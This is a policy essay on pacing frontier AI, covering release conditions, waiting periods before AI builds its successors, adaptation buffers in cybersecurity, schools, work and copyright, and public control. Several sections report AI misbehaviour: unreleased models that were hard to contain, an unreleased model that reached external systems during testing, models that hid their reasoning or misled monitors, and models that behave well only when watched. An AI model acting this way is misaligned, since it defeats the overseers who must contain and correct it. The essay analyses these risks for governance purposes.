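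The Astra case is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a launch to meet its own standards, but weaker evidence that those standards are good. Outsiders can't tell whether the model narrowly missed a demanding threshold or failed badly on an easy one. Nobody outside the company could have enforced the threshold if OpenAI had decided to waive it.

The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily fix the underlying cause, and he wanted evidence that any improvement held beyond those tests. A company that repeatedly adjusts a model until it passes may end up with a safer model or with one that has only learned to pass the tests, and the public can't tell which from the release alone.

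Conditions can also apply before release. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cybersecurity tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause delayed the creation of a more capable model. A condition on release alone would have let OpenAI continue the training and use the resulting model internally.

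### Slow outside, fast inside

The main weakness of pacing by release is that a developer can privately use much stronger models while the public receives new ones slowly and safely.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report mostly by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the most valuable use of an advanced model may be to automate the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive. A developer whose models help improve its next models can pull further ahead of its rivals, and releasing less gives those rivals less to learn from. Some models might therefore only ever be used inside the company.

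Stix and colleagues concentrate on two dangers. The first is that a model might secretly pursue aims its developer didn't intend while it helps to build and check its successors. The second is that a company might gain so much power from internal progress that it could undermine democratic institutions before anyone outside knew about the progress. An internal model may also have fewer safeguards than the version sold to customers.

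By late 2026 there was evidence of the gap they had expected. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, described unreleased models at both companies that were far more powerful than the public ones and hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release them safely. Some people at the companies wanted to keep future frontier models internal, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

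The sources were anonymous, so readers can't check their accounts of the tests. But the companies certainly have stronger internal models, because they have publicly shown what those models can do. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from some kinds of misuse, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that it "doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson said Anthropic's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements at that company could slow its releases. If internal work continues at full speed, slower releases will widen the gap between the models companies use internally and those the public can use.

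Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The internal delay matters because AI already speeds up Anthropic's research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

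Stix and colleagues recommend that companies:

- test models for hidden aims before using them internally;
- limit which staff can use the most advanced models, and for what;
- set up a board and a technical team to supervise internal use;
- tell selected government agencies what an internal model can do and how the company has tested it;
- prepare emergency plans with governments.

These measures would make internal use safer and more visible. They don't set its speed, except where a test fails.

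### A wait before building the next model

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His November follow-up proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of AI models.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the delay much longer. Amodei does not want to forbid all use of AI to develop AI. Companies have for years used their models for ordinary jobs such as writing code to filter data. But he thinks it would be dangerous for a model to build its successor, and that one the next, without any human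 intervention or understanding, and that AI may soon be able to do this. He proposes a delay because it is hard to say where between these extremes the law should draw a line.

Anthropic has adopted a weaker version as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve the capabilities of later models. That gives its staff much longer to find problems than the 24-hour review that preceded internal use of Mythos Preview. Separately, the company delayed the initial large-scale training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

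A 90-day wait does not delay the next model by 90 days, because researchers continue with the best model they already have. Suppose a new model would let them work 1.5 times as fast as the old one does. In 90 days with the old model, they complete work that would have taken 60 days with the new one. They have lost 30 days. In general, for a wait that the researchers can fill with useful work:

delay per generation = waiting period × (1 − 1 / speed-up)

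where the speed-up is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old. If it is only 1.1, a 90-day wait costs about 8 days. If it is 3, the wait costs 60 days. A waiting period therefore has little effect while each model is only slightly more useful for research than the last, and a larger one when the improvements become dramatic.

Forecasters have estimated the total effect with more detailed models of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest model to estimate how long superintelligence would be delayed.

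| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay before superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

These numbers agree quite well, but they come from the same family of models, so the agreement doesn't show much. Lifland's numbers are the middle values of wide ranges. He also assumes, generously by his own account, that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay, during which other research continued, pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

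As Gould and Bostock point out, Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would add about a sixth of one year. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher about Anthropic's pledge to wait 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that its makers can't stop, and that research stops during each wait. Even then, he calculates, we would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should stop altogether.

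Some alternatives slow research more directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that developers disclose how they use their computing power, that an auditor check the figures, and that developers shift computing power away from making models more capable and towards customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes the option of limiting how capable a model may be if a company uses it to automate AI research. This limit might rise over time.

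A cap on research compute would slow AI research immediately, while a required delay before deployment would have more effect later, when each new model speeds up research a lot. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would combine the two if politics allowed. They also distinguish delays on internal use alone from delays that also cover public release. A delay that covers both keeps a dangerous model away from everyone, but it also makes the public wait longer to see what the model does.

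### Public for 90 days first

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) supports Amodei's waiting period but adds the condition that no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days.

Suppose a company finishes training a model on day 0 and needs 45 days to prepare it for release. If the wait is 90 days, Amodei's rule lets the company start using the model to build its successor on day 90. Under Patel's rule, the 90 days begin only on day 45, so the company has to wait until day 135.

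| Time needed to prepare the release | Amodei's rule, 90-day wait | Patel's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days | Day 90 | Day 135 |
| 120 days | Day 90 | Day 210 |
| The company never releases the model | Day 90 | Never |

The most important difference is in the bottom row. Amodei's waiting period would let a company use a secret model for research after three months, while Patel's would make the company choose between keeping the model secret and using it to build the next one.

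Patel applies the rule to Anthropic's Mythos and its public counterpart, Fable. A simple 90-day wait starting on 24 February 2026, when staff began using Mythos Preview, would have ended on 25 May. Patel's 90 days, counted from Fable's launch on 9 June, would have ended on 7 September. A legislature would have to decide whether to count days when a model is offline, as Fable was for 19 days. If those days didn't count, Patel's wait would have ended on 26 September.

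Patel expects that developers would learn more about alignment from public use, the public and governments would see what AI can do, the leading company would find it harder to gather power in secret, and companies would have less reason to race. The second and third benefits follow fairly directly from the rule, because outsiders would always have had access to the models that were building the next generation. The effect on racing is less clear. A rival that knows what the leader has may be less inclined to assume the worst, but a release can also push rivals to move faster, as ChatGPT's probably did. Patel suggests that public versions might refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use them for it during the wait.

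He also argues that without such a rule the gap between internal and public models will grow. Part of the reason is that a fixed lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability when progress speeds up. If some measure of capability doubles every six months, a model that is three months ahead scores about 1.4 times as high. If it doubles every two months, the same lead makes its score about 2.8 times as high.

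Patel thinks the delay will also lengthen. To release a model, a company has to build safeguards and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud providers, deal with lawyers, and train the model for tasks unrelated to AI research, such as designing slides. All of this takes effort away from the next model. Releases may also become unpopular if each one threatens more jobs, whereas the public is less likely to object to progress it can't see.

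The commercial reason to release models may weaken. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reproduces a passage of Patel's essay that cites a leaked letter from an investment fund, Situational Awareness. The letter estimated that Anthropic itself accounted for roughly a third of all use of Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year, and that training, experiments and Anthropic's own use of Claude took up more than 70% of the company's computing power. These are an investor's unaudited estimates, but if they are even roughly right, Anthropic already uses most of its computing power for purposes other than serving customers.

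### Models too dangerous to release

The obvious objection to Patel's rule is that some models may be too dangerous to release to the public. A determined user might keep trying requests until a model helped design a biological weapon, and the developer's monitoring might miss it. On this view, a rule that encourages companies to release their strongest models makes a catastrophe more likely.

Patel replies that a company that can't trust a model with the public shouldn't trust it to build a more powerful one. He compares this to keeping a pit bull out of the park because it is too dangerous, then leaving it at home with the baby. He argues that if monitors can't catch a user making a weapon, they can't catch AI agents corrupting the next model's training data. He thinks a company must solve all the problems of public release, and others, before letting a model work on its successor.

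That is mostly right about loss of control but less so about misuse. A model that faithfully does whatever its user asks would help a terrorist as readily as a chemist if it were released to the public, but it might be quite safe if only a small group of trusted researchers could use it. A company could also monitor a thousand internal sessions much more closely than a hundred million public ones. So a model that is unfit for release can still be suitable for some work on its successor.

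The unreleased models Mills describes don't seem to fit that picture. Her sources worried that people would misuse the models, but also that the models were hard to contain and that some hid their reasoning or misled monitors about it. These are reasons to keep a model away from AI research as well as from the public, and Patel's reply is strong here. His rule also wouldn't force a company to publish anything. The company could keep a dangerous model private and use it to look for software flaws, for example, as long as it didn't use the model to build the next one.

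Ninety days of public use without incident would not prove that a model was ready to do frontier AI research. AdamYedidia, who otherwise found the essay persuasive, doubts this part of it. Ordinary users ask for help with essays and spreadsheets, and they don't give a model free access to a data centre. A model that behaved well only when it expected someone to check might also pass. And if the public version refused to do frontier AI research, as Patel suggests it might, the public would never see how it behaved when doing the work that the rule is about.

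The rule also gives developers a reason to rush their safeguards, although Patel says they should take the time to build them properly. Each day a company cuts from its preparations lets it start using the successor a day sooner. If it finished its safeguards in 20 days instead of 45, it could start using the successor on day 110 instead of day 135. The rule would need separate conditions for release, preferably ones that someone outside the company could check.

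### Getting around the rules

Either rule needs a clear starting point. Training doesn't always have an obvious end, since a company can keep adjusting a model for months. It might submit an early version, wait out the delay, and then use a much-improved one. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that developers file a hash of each version with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, so a changed model has a different one. Developers could use each version internally only for safety testing until a set number of days after its filing. That is stricter than Amodei's rule, which blocks only work on future models.

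A company might also improve its models in many small steps and claim that no version was significantly more capable than the last. annawang would compare each new version with the last model that had completed its wait, so that small gains added up. She would let developers keep training a model during the wait, because a ban might lead them to set aside fewer versions for testing.

Then there is the question of what counts as building a successor. Work on making a model more reliable can be safety research and can also make the model more useful. A company could describe a project as safety work, or keep the new model away from research while its researchers use data that the model has generated. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, discuss a California bill from December 2026 that would put a waiting period into law. It tries to cover generated material of this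 kind, but they find other gaps:

- It exempts models trained with less than a set amount of computing, although a new small model can outperform an older large one.
- It may let a developer's customers do AI research with the new model and pass the results back.
- Its definition of the banned uses may be too vague to enforce.

A company could also evade Patel's rule by releasing a model in name only. It could charge a price that almost nobody would pay, limit access to a few thousand people, or sell a much weaker version under the same name. Some weakening is legitimate, since Patel wants public models to have safeguards. A regulator would therefore have to decide how many people must be able to use the public model and how closely it must match the internal one, and would need access to both to compare them.

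## Judging whether society has adapted

A staged release or a waiting period gives people time to adapt, but they may not use it. To decide whether a delay was long enough, someone has to check what changed during it.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. Weakening or withholding a model does change these, so they class it separately, as "capability modification". They compare this to the distinction in climate policy between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

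They trace harm along a chain. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Society can step in at three points after the capability has spread:

- Avoidance makes the dangerous use less likely, by making it harder or by threatening punishment.
- Defence makes the use less likely to succeed.
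- Remedy limits the damage when it does succeed.

Suppose a criminal uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, which are tailored to trick a particular employee into giving away access. The employer can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise such emails (defence), and keep some false documents on its servers so that a thief who gets in can't tell which ones to believe (remedy).

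The chain also suggests a rough calculation:

total damage = dangerous uses × share that succeed × average damage per success

If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed and each success costs $50,000, the damage is $5 million. If AI quadruples the attempts and nothing else changes, the damage rises to $20 million. But if training cuts the success rate to 5% and better recovery plans cut the cost to $25,000, the damage falls back to $5 million. Society has fully kept up in this example, but an official who counted only attempts would think it was failing to adapt.

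Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure the results. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki (2026) use the word more broadly, describing AI resilience as the organisations, systems and individuals that could help society "anticipate, withstand, adapt to, and rapidly recover from" disruption by AI. They want an international organisation that could, among other things, coordinate a slowdown when resilience falls behind, but they don't explain how anyone would know that it had.

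Their example of resilience is the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies added seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. The car also illustrates the difference between adoption and adaptation. Buying cars was adoption, and the number of cars on the road is a poor measure of how safe the roads are. Similarly, the number of people who use ChatGPT measures how far AI has spread rather than how well society has adapted, and a company that buys subscriptions for its staff hasn't necessarily prepared for AI's effects. Adoption contributes to adaptation when the tool is itself a defence, as when a hospital uses AI to look for flaws in its own software, though someone still has to fix them.

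### Where the buffer idea comes from

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, introduced the idea of the adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was responding to people who wanted to keep dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands indefinitely.

Toner objects that although the best model at any given time costs more and more to train, the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Toner asks readers to imagine that nuclear bombs needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Governments would then have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land. She thinks a permanent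 ban on a fixed AI ability would become similarly invasive and would still fail.

A temporary delay is more realistic, and Toner supports it if people use the time, for example to help infrastructure operators improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment. She offers these only as a sketch and says she is no expert in either field. She says the buffer can begin before a capability exists, once people can clearly forecast it, so better forecasting lengthens the buffer, as does a later release. The first working model is a safer starting point for checking afterwards, though, because people can argue for years about whether a forecast was clear.

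Toner also describes how the strategy could fail. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. If several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She doesn't expect buffers to help much against AI systems that escape human control, since people have no experience adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

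### A procedure

These ideas can be turned into four steps that an official, an auditor or a citizens' panel could follow.

1. **Name the capability and the harm.** "Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help" is a capability. Claude Mythos Preview is a product, and an assessor who tracks products will have to start again with every new version.
2. **Date the capability's first appearance and its wide availability.** For misuse, the second date is when an ordinary attacker can use the capability without effective safeguards.
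3. **Date the response.** An announcement, a rule that takes effect and a change that reaches the people at risk can be months apart, so the assessor should record all three before calculating the margin.
4. **Ask whether the response works.** The assessor should choose a measure of harm before seeing the results, and should find something to compare them with.

The second step is harder than it looks, because a developer can make a model public while restricting one of its abilities. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its safeguards passed questions on some topics to an older, weaker model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a later test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from a cyberattack benchmark. Users without special access were blocked on the first prompt of every task. With the access Anthropic gives to approved teams who attack systems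 to test them, the same model completed 34 of the 50.

At the fourth step, the answer will often be that nobody knows. A developer can then reasonably go ahead and keep watching if the possible harm is minor, but the uncertainty is a reason to wait if the harm would be severe and hard to reverse.

### Cybersecurity

Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview is the closest thing to a planned test of an adaptation buffer. It began on 7 April 2026, under the name Project Glasswing, with about 50 organisations. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, including some in power, water and healthcare, the kind that people worry about most. The first group had nine weeks before Fable 5 went on general sale, and the second had at most a week.

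Because of Fable's safeguards, attackers still didn't have the full capability in June. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight model trailed the closed frontier in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in earlier tests. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, a freely downloadable equivalent would have arrived between August and November 2026. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Together, these projections give a buffer of 4 to 14 months. Four months may be too low, because AISI also found that Mythos Preview was well above the existing trend.

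Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It gave the most detail about open-source software, which anyone may inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
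|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some that nobody had checked | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had thus fixed 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic pointed out that it was early in the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public, and that it had probably missed some unannounced fixes. But it also acknowledged that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. The model had made flaws easy to find, but people still had to check, report and repair them.

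Companies that repaired their own code did better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Corporate customers also patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. That weakens the case that defenders needed a private head start, since a public model was enough for much of the work.

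In October, Anthropic reported that Glasswing had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own open-source scanning had found another 5,500 up to October. It had so far rated more than 33,000 of them as serious. These figures don't show how many flaws have been fixed.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined the public ledger where Anthropic tracks its findings in open-source software. On 2 November the ledger listed 37,966 findings and marked 217 as fixed. In the previous eight weeks it had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, called this "a staggering failure".

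The ledger lists 217 fixes, about 4% of the 5,500 verified flaws. The usual figure of 0.6% is unfair to the project because it divides the fixes by all 37,966 findings, many of which are candidates that nobody has confirmed. The ledger is also probably missing fixes, because Anthropic updates it in occasional batches and VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. Still, no plausible correction would make repair look nearly as fast as discovery. Reports can also waste maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and had confirmed only six, all of low severity.

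In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details outsiders would need to check its data. He also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If he is right, attackers could already have been using other models to find flaws just as well in April, and keeping Mythos private gained little time. AISI's tests count against him on attacks, since Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps it had seen, but they don't settle whether Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws.

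Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck tracked. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but we would expect the same result if defenders had repaired the flaws before attackers got to them. We therefore can't tell from this figure whether the response worked.

Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that public disclosures of flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Part of the problem is that attackers can use AI to study a patch, work out what it repairs and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. In one case from February, a group was exploiting a flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups had joined in within a week. Once a patch is published, people therefore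 have limited time to install it before attackers can exploit the flaw it repairs.

Rushed patching can also cause harm. Hendrix and Faler (2026) note in *Bugmageddon?* that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in a single monthly update in July and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws Mythos found. In November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week, which suggests that rushed patches were breaking things. An assessor who counted patches would have recorded all this patching as progress.

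On this evidence, large companies with their own security staff made real use of the buffer, but volunteer maintainers couldn't. A longer delay would have helped the volunteers only if it came with people to do the repairs. The capabilities that society must adapt to also keep growing. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can reliably complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continued, the tasks would be about six times as long after a year, so an assessment made in spring could be badly out of date by winter.

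### Schools

The first AI capability to worry schools was writing students' assignments. GPT-3 could produce passable essays in 2020, and ChatGPT made this ability free to the public on 30 November 2022. Schools had more than two years to prepare in between, but hardly any knew it because few teachers had heard of GPT-3.

New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, about five weeks after its launch, but lifted the block in May. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (Education Week, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the city announced a new ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles, the other of the two largest US school districts, announced a moratorium for all students. The speed of New York's first response means little because the block didn't last. If we count from ChatGPT's launch to the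 new bans, the response took almost four years.

A ban is what Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. It makes one harmful use harder, at least at school, but also blocks helpful uses. Evidence about which uses are helpful is limited. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which (about 3%) could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

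That finding supports rules that distinguish using AI as a tutor from using it as a ghostwriter. A complete ban doesn't make that distinction, but it is simpler to enforce, and a district might sensibly prefer one for young children while researchers learn more. A moratorium is more a way to gain time than a finished response, so whether it counts as adaptation depends on whether Los Angeles uses the pause to change how it teaches and tests. The bans are about three months old, so nobody can yet tell whether they have improved learning.

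### Work

With jobs, the procedure runs into trouble at the first step, because researchers disagree about whether the harm has happened.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

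These results conflict less than they appear to, because an employer can stop recruiting juniors without dismissing anyone, which would hurt young applicants long before it changed the total number of jobs. The American and French findings fit that explanation. The Canadian finding is a reason not to blame AI too quickly, because a weak economy also hurts new recruits first, including in jobs that AI barely affects. The results may also differ simply because the three countries do.

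None of the three findings shows whether a response worked. Suitable responses might include a defence, such as apprenticeships that replace lost entry-level jobs, or a remedy, such as income support. An assessor would judge a response by comparing young people who received it with similar people who didn't. Low unemployment alone would not be evidence of adaptation, because employers might be slow to adopt AI. In that case workers would still be inside the buffer, and the harm could arrive later with nobody better prepared.

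Waiting for clear statistics is risky. Bernardi and colleagues warn that mass job losses could cause discontent and instability that would be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation. Officials may therefore have to act on the American result while it is still disputed.

### Copyright

Court rulings are the easiest response to put a date on. In May 2020 Thomson Reuters sued ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had used summaries of court cases from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service to train a rival legal search tool. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that this was not fair use, the exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. The ruling came more than six years and four months after the lawsuit began, and more than five years after ROSS closed in January 2021.

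The ruling also left the larger question open. The Rio Times explains in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) that the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI. Two California judges had found in June 2025 that AI companies' training was fair use, though one of them said such copying would often be illegal. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). When the Third Circuit ruled, ChatGPT had been on the market for almost four years.

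Compensation came faster than changes in legal doctrine. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, less than two years after the authors sued. The settlement is a substantial remedy for the people it covers, but it doesn't establish what the next developer may copy, so it does little to prevent the same dispute from recurring.

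Courts can have good reason to be slow. Judges who had ruled on generative AI in 2020 would have been guessing about products that didn't exist yet. But developers kept training models during the delay, and each year of training makes it harder for a court to order them to start again. Legislatures can be slow too, so affected writers had no obviously faster option.

### The four fields side by side

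| Field | When the capability became widely available | Response and its type | Time taken | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Between August 2026 and June 2027 without safeguards (projections) | Selected users find and repair flaws from April 2026 (defence) | About two weeks per patched serious open-source flaw, with a growing queue | Partly; large companies have coped better than volunteers |
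| Schools | November 2022 | Bans in New York and Los Angeles, September 2026 (avoidance) | Almost 4 years, after a short-lived block in 2023 | Too early to tell |
| Work | From late 2022 | None that the three studies test | Unknown | Unknown; researchers dispute the harm itself |
| Copyright | November 2022 for chatbots | Appeal ruling in the ROSS case, September 2026 (remedy) | Over 6 years from the filing of the suit | It settles one kind of tool and leaves chatbots open |

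These should be judged separately for each capability rather than averaged into a score for society as a whole. A developer deciding whether to release a model that is better at hacking needs to know about patches, and shouldn't have to wait for a copyright appeal. The limit is the slowest response that the capability requires. For software flaws, that might be a small hospital installing updates twice a year, even if every large software company is ready.

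The table also suggests that early warning helps little unless someone is responsible for acting on it. Glasswing's partners had named staff, a list of flaws and a deadline. Schools had similar warning in 2020 that essay-writing software was coming, but nobody in particular was responsible for responding to it.

### The missing comparison

Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale in April 2026, so nobody can observe what would have happened if it had. Attacks might have surged, or the alarm might have pushed companies to patch faster than they did. Every gradual release has this problem, because no second society received the same model all at once. Evidence that people coped is therefore consistent with gradual release having helped a lot, a little or not at all.

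Researchers could make narrower comparisons, such as between Glasswing's partners and similar organisations that had to wait. But Anthropic chose partners whose failure could be catastrophic, and they probably had better security teams to begin with. If a future programme has more qualified applicants than places, it could draw lots for who goes first, which would make the comparison much fairer. At the very least, the developer could publish how many flaws each group of partners found, how many they fixed and how long it took. Researchers could also compare school districts, since pupils of the same age in different cities now live under different rules. This would test the districts' responses but not gradual release itself, because every district got ChatGPT on the same day.

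Most of this experience comes from chatbots, and adapting to them may not prepare anyone for autonomous agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. A teacher can keep students from using a chatbot to write essays by having them write in class, but that won't stop an agent from logging in to the school's website and completing a term's homework. Similarly, an office that has learned to check letters drafted by AI would still have to learn how to supervise a system that sends them.

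Some defences carry over better than others. A repaired software flaw is closed to people, chatbots and agents alike. In its May update, Anthropic also recommended requiring more than a password to log in and keeping detailed records of network activity, because these measures help even when a patch arrives late. Rules that assume a person is typing each request are likely to carry over worst. At the fourth step, an assessor can test for this by asking whether each response would still work if the AI were acting alone.

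## Whether the public should decide, and which decisions

An assessor can count how many hospitals have repaired a software flaw, but deciding whether that is enough to release a model that can exploit the flaw also requires a judgment about how much harm is acceptable and who should bear it. If 80% of hospitals are ready, releasing the model exposes patients at the other 20%, while waiting keeps a useful tool from everyone. The developer usually makes this judgment now, though the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both say that developers shouldn't decide such things alone.

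### What the executives say

In November 2025, Dario Amodei told Anderson Cooper of the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he was uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI. Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied, as Rogelberg (2025) recounts in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*. Amodei gave his discomfort as a reason to regulate AI. A year later he wrote that his essays had constantly called for AI to be "governed by legitimate democratic processes", as quoted by Lovely (2026) in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*.

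OpenAI has made a more explicit promise. Altman put "democratization" first among the company's principles in April 2026, and said it required democratic processes and egalitarian principles for key decisions about AI. He didn't say which decisions he meant or what the processes would be.

In October, Altman told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and the agency it gives people. According to *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026), he would not give up those benefits even if doing so guaranteed that nobody would use AI for hacking, fraud or other abuse. He excluded the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that trade.

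Altman's claim that some harm is worth accepting is reasonable. Societies accept some road deaths in order to have cars, and a rule that tolerated no misuse would forbid almost every useful tool. But legislatures, rather than carmakers, set speed limits. One can accept Altman's claim and still deny that OpenAI should choose the amount of harm, which it now does whenever it releases a model.

The two executives also seem to have different kinds of public control in mind. In an August interview, described in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears* (2026), Altman said that people should "deeply control the future". He worried that people frightened by AI would give up a lot of liberty for safety and leave a few in charge. Much of his remedy is to give as many people as possible access to capable AI, which gives them more power over their own affairs. Amodei talks mainly about regulation, which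 can give voters power over the developer.

Lovely doubts that Amodei's position is democratic at all. Lovely says that the companies are trying to build machines that replace people, and that nobody voted for this or would. His prediction about how people would vote may be wrong, but he is right that the decision whether to build a system comes before any decision about releasing it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) likewise makes whether to build the system the first collective decision in its outline of AI development.

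### The case for public control

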